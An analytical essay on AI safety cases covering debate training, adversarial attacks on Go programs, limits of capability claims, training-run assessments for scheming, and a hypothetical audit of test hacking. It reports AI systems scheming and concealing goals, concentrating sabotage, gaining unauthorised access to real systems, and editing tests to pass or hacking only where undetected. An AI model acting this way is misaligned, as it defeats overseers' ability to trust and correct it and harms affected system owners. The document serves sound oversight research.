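Buhl and colleagues connect equilibrium with truth by imagining a process, M, that produces every possible argument and counterargument and has a judge assess each line of debate. Running M would take far too much computation. They argue that a debate between well-trained models gives nearly the same answer by following only one line, much as one game of Go between strong players is evidence about which moves were best.

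Because training can reach only an approximate equilibrium, debate can reproduce only a slightly altered version of M. The argument therefore assumes that M is stable, meaning that small changes in its input probabilities don't change its answer. Buhl and colleagues don't yet know how to support this assumption. In the protocol they have in mind, the system doesn't answer unstable questions, so instability would make it less useful but not necessarily less safe.

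*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2025) presents a protocol designed to deal with obfuscated arguments. In such an argument, a debater breaks a false claim into q subclaims. One of them is false, but neither debater can feasibly find out which. Suppose the question is whether a large number is prime. A dishonest debater can divide the possible factors into ranges and claim that no range contains an actual factor. If the number is the product of two large primes, some of these subclaims must be false, but finding one could be as hard as factoring the number. Under the older debate rules, an opponent who knew the number wasn't prime could still lose because they couldn't point to a false subclaim.

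In the new protocol, the opponent is an estimator that gives each subclaim a probability. If it suspects one error in ten subclaims, it can give each 90%. The prover can't show which probability is too high, because it can't locate the error either. Brown-Cohen and colleagues find that if the prover obfuscates again in the next round, the estimator's probability is off by at most 1/q² for q subclaims, or one percentage point for ten.

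This figure describes a capable estimator's error within the protocol, so it can't be used as the error rate of a partly trained model. Buhl and colleagues don't give values for ε′ and ε. To estimate ε′, a developer would need to know how far the models are from equilibrium and how much each departure raises the error rate.

Getting closer to equilibrium helps only if the judge is reliable. Random mistakes by the judge should average out during training, but if the judge always falls for a certain kind of argument, using that argument becomes the winning strategy. Further training would then make the model better at misleading the judge, so stopping earlier might be safer.

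### What continued training can repair

Even a model at equilibrium could behave differently after deployment, because it receives new kinds of questions or because it behaved well only during training. Buhl and colleagues propose to keep debating every answer and action during deployment and to retrain the model every k steps. They limit the argument to low-stakes settings, where a few bad decisions between updates can do only a little damage.

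If ρ is the most that one decision can cost and T is the number of decisions, the total loss compared with an aligned system grows like

ρk√T + ρε′T,

up to constant factors. The first term is the cost of adapting during deployment, and the second is the cost of mistakes that remain at equilibrium. Take ρ = 1, k = 10 and ε′ = 1%, and ignore the constants. After a million decisions, each term is 10,000. After 100 million, the first is 100,000 and the second is a million. Continued training can therefore make drift cheap, but it can't repair a reward that tolerates mistakes. Nor does the formula apply if the initial training never got near equilibrium.

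Each retraining also creates a new model. Buhl and colleagues note that retraining could make the agent more capable, so that it needs fewer bad actions to do serious harm. This undermines the last claim in the safety case, which depends on sabotage taking at least some number, Z, of bad actions.

Suppose the agent takes 1,000 actions per run and sabotage takes at least 30 bad ones. If errors are independent, an error rate of 1% gives about a one in five million chance of that many errors in a run. At 3%, the chance is about one half. The safety case is therefore very sensitive to an error rate that nobody can yet derive. Assuming independence is also optimistic for an agent that might be scheming. An agent that made 30 bad actions in every third run and none in the others would have the same average error rate of 1%. Resetting the datacentre keeps errors from accumulating across runs, but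 an agent could still concentrate its errors in one run.

Buhl and colleagues accept that the claims about deployment do not hold in high-stakes settings, where a few errors could cause a catastrophe before retraining corrects them. Overall, they judge the argument "not strong with current techniques". They see it as a guide to the research still needed, and suggest combining it with independent evidence, such as behavioural tests and studies of models' internal activity.

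### Superhuman Go programs that lost to trained opponents

Self-play Go gives some idea of how far strong play can be from equilibrium. The program learns by playing against itself, in a zero-sum game with exact rules and no fallible judge. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained opponents specifically to beat KataGo, a leading Go program. The opponents won more than 97% of games against KataGo at superhuman settings, although they didn't win by playing Go well.

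We can express this as a distance from equilibrium. When two copies of KataGo play each other and take each colour equally often, each wins half the games on average. A player who switched to the adversary's policy would win more than 97%. If a win is worth 1, switching gains the player at least 0.47. In an approximate equilibrium, no player could gain more than a small amount by switching. Games between copies of KataGo could not have revealed this, because both players had the same weakness.

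The attack also worked without further training against other superhuman Go programs, so the underlying weakness is unlikely to be an accident of one training run. Wang and colleagues found that the weakness persisted even in versions of KataGo trained to resist the attack.

In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested three defenses for a Go program: training on hand-constructed positions, repeated rounds of training against new adversaries, and a different network architecture. Some protected the program against known attacks, but none withstood newly trained adversaries. Most of the reliable new attacks belonged to the same broad class as the old ones.

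The Go results weaken the hunch that exploration hacking would be the main obstacle in debate, because KataGo's losses can be explained without supposing that it was hiding anything. The results also support freezing one debater and training an opponent against it, as long as the opponent is new each time. If the opponent finds a weakness, the models aren't at equilibrium, but if it doesn't, the developer learns only that an opponent with that much training failed to find one.

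Go is a harsher test than ordinary use in one respect, which is that opponents can train to exploit KataGo. KataGo is still superhuman against opponents who haven't done so, and a debate-trained model might likewise answer most ordinary questions correctly. But average performance against familiar opponents isn't enough for the safety case, because debate itself trains the prover to find weaknesses in the estimator, and the safety case allows for a model that is actively trying to cause harm.

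### Why claims about limited capability expire

Current safety assessments mostly avoid the equilibrium problem because they rely on what existing models can and can't do. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues that severe, pervasive misalignment is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed. It draws on experience with earlier models, experiments with deliberately adversarial training processes, an analysis of how Anthropic trained its current Claude models, and direct assessments of those models. None of this evidence requires training to have converged. However, experience with earlier models is informative only if the relevant traits change gradually, and the report lists sudden changes with scale among its limitations.

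Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed this argument for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk of catastrophe was low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, not because of safeguards or alignment training. They considered the report's evidence much too weak to rule out misalignment with confidence, and doubted that its methods would detect a higher risk if there were one. The review was relatively light and relied entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but made no redactions.

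A claim that a model isn't capable of something dangerous applies to particular weights used with particular tools. Developers continue training largely to make models more capable, so they should expect the claim to become less secure with each update. A claim that a model is safe because it has good values could also fail after more training, but developers aren't deliberately training the model to have worse values.

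In June, METR (2026) tested Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of METR's hardest software tasks, but they weren't hard enough to set an upper bound on the model's capabilities. The model solved some that no public model METR had previously tested could solve. METR still thought the model was probably unable to fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks, partly because of the general trend in capabilities. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

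A developer who relies on a capability claim should decide in advance when to repeat the tests. Suppose a model completes 40% of a set of dangerous tasks, the limit is 60%, and the score has never risen by more than 5 percentage points per 1,000 updates. At that rate, the score could reach the limit in 4,000 updates. Testing every 1,000 updates would leave some margin, but a sudden jump could still push the score past the limit between tests.

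*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) similarly criticizes alignment safety cases in general. Established safety-critical industries use safety cases to manage risks throughout a system's life, but work on AI alignment has mostly used them to justify a system after development. An argument about unfinished training especially needs regular updates, because further training may soon change the model it describes.

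### Assessing the training run

Tests of the final model can also miss something that was visible earlier in training. Apollo Research's *We need 3rd party Training-Run Assessments* (2026) proposes that outside evaluators examine both the finished model and how developers produced it. Its main concern is scheming, in which a model covertly pursues misaligned goals while hiding its intentions or abilities.

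According to Apollo Research, a scheming model evades detection only if it is good at choosing when to misbehave and its reasoning is too obscure for people to predict what it would do in other situations. Either property could develop late in training, so an earlier checkpoint might reveal a goal that the final model conceals. Apollo is very uncertain about this but considers it likely, and notes that scheming could also remain undetectable throughout training.

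Apollo describes three levels of access:

- **Checkpoint evaluations** test intermediate models without showing the evaluator any training data.
- **Data inspections** cover the training examples, the tasks and rewards used in reinforcement learning, and the model's attempts at those tasks.
- **Process reviews** examine what the developer changed during training and why.

Inspecting training data can help explain a change seen in checkpoint evaluations. For example, if two nearby checkpoints differ sharply in how often they mention the grader, the developer could share only the data used to train the model between them. The evaluator could then look for a faulty dataset, which might be easy to fix, or a more general pressure across hundreds of tasks.

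Process reviews address the risk that when a developer adjusts training until a warning sign disappears, the adjustment may remove only the sign and not its cause. If each fix had a 10% chance of doing this, 20 independent fixes would have an 88% chance of hiding at least one problem. The absence of warning signs in the final model would then be weaker evidence of safety than it seems. Nobody yet knows how much of this adjustment is acceptable.

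Developers already do some of this work. Apollo notes that Anthropic has described part of it as "training monitoring", and Anthropic's August report includes a section on automated monitoring during training and evaluations. OpenAI also gave outside researchers access to o3 checkpoints, which allowed Højmark and colleagues to find the upward trend in reward-seeking described in "Predicting later behaviour from checkpoints".

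Such monitoring depends on searching the right records. In July, Anthropic scanned about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity evaluations and found three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real systems. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that this search missed a set of transcripts, which included a fourth incident involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts, including some from reinforcement learning, and found no other case as severe.

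Apollo plans to carry out third-party assessments, so it would benefit if they became standard. It also concedes that nobody knows how to test correctly for scheming, even with perfect access. Developers would have to reveal some of their most valuable secrets to evaluators who are still working out their methods. Checkpoint evaluations are the easiest to start with, because developers can run them on their own computers while training continues, without delaying a release.

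### Auditing a claim about test hacking

In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) argues that AI companies' claims about loss of control are too imprecise to verify or disprove. Cotra, who works at METR, would prefer that outside investigators produce and publish more evidence instead of checking companies' existing claims. But making a claim precise can show what evidence is missing, as an invented example illustrates.

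Suppose a developer trains a coding model by reinforcement learning for 12,000 updates and announces that the model does not hack its tests, for example by editing them so that they pass.

The auditor first identifies which model the safety claim covers. The developer tested the checkpoint from update 12,000 but released a quantised version with different instructions, so the auditor repeats the tests on the released version. The claim then applies to one frozen system and doesn't depend on training having reached equilibrium.

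The next step is to compare the test prompts with real use. The auditor runs 3,000 tasks, 2,700 short and 300 long, and the grader finds no hacks. If real use had the same mix, the hacking rate would be below about 0.1% with 95% confidence. But half of the customers' tasks are long. The model could hack 1% of long tasks and still have a 5% chance of passing all 300, so the bound for the customers' mix is about 0.5%. Long tasks deserve extra attention because METR (2026), in a June progress report, described agents cheating in some apparently successful runs on tasks that take people many hours.

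The grader may also miss some hacks. The auditor plants 200 hacks in a separate set of transcripts, and the grader catches 160, or 80%. If real hacks are equally easy to catch, the bound rises to about 0.6%. The auditor also gives the model 300 tasks that no honest solution can pass, so any success on them must be a hack, whether or not the grader flags it.

The developer plans another 2,000 updates, so the auditor runs ten branches of that length with different data orders. None starts hacking, but with so few branches, the chance that a new one would start could still be as high as 26%. The developer therefore shouldn't extend the claim to the updated model.

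Next, the auditor looks for signs of a transient in the saved checkpoints:

| Update | Answers that hack the tests | Answers that discuss how the tests are scored |
|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | 0% | 2% |
| 7,000 | 4% | 5% |
| 9,000 | 0% | 9% |
| 12,000 | 0% | 14% |

According to the training log, the developer noticed the hacking at update 7,000 and added 2,000 examples of honest solutions. Hacking then disappeared from the tests, but the model discussed scoring increasingly often. The model may have stopped hacking, or it may have learned to hack only where it predicts that it won't be detected. The auditor can try to distinguish these explanations by running kinds of tests that the added examples didn't cover and by training a new adversary to search for prompts that lead to hacking. Even if neither method finds any hacking, the increased discussion of scoring is a reason to test later checkpoints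 often.

After the audit, the developer could claim with 95% confidence that the released system hacks at most 0.6% of tasks in the customers' current mix, assuming the grader catches 80% of hacks. If customers run 100,000 tasks a day, this allows about 600 hacks a day. Whether that is acceptable depends on how much harm a single hack can do and whether hacks could combine to cause something worse.

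The developer should also announce in advance what would lead it to withdraw the claim. One confirmed hack disproves the original announcement but is compatible with a rate of 0.6%. Suppose the developer uses the same grader to check a random sample of 1,000 customer tasks each week. If the true rate were at the 0.6% bound, the grader would find about five hacks a week, and ten or more in only about 3% of weeks, so finding ten would be a sensible reason to withdraw the claim and investigate. The developer should also withdraw it if the grader turns out to miss more hacks than the audit assumed, or if customers start submitting a larger share of long tasks. It should repeat the audit before applying the claim to new weights, instructions or tools.
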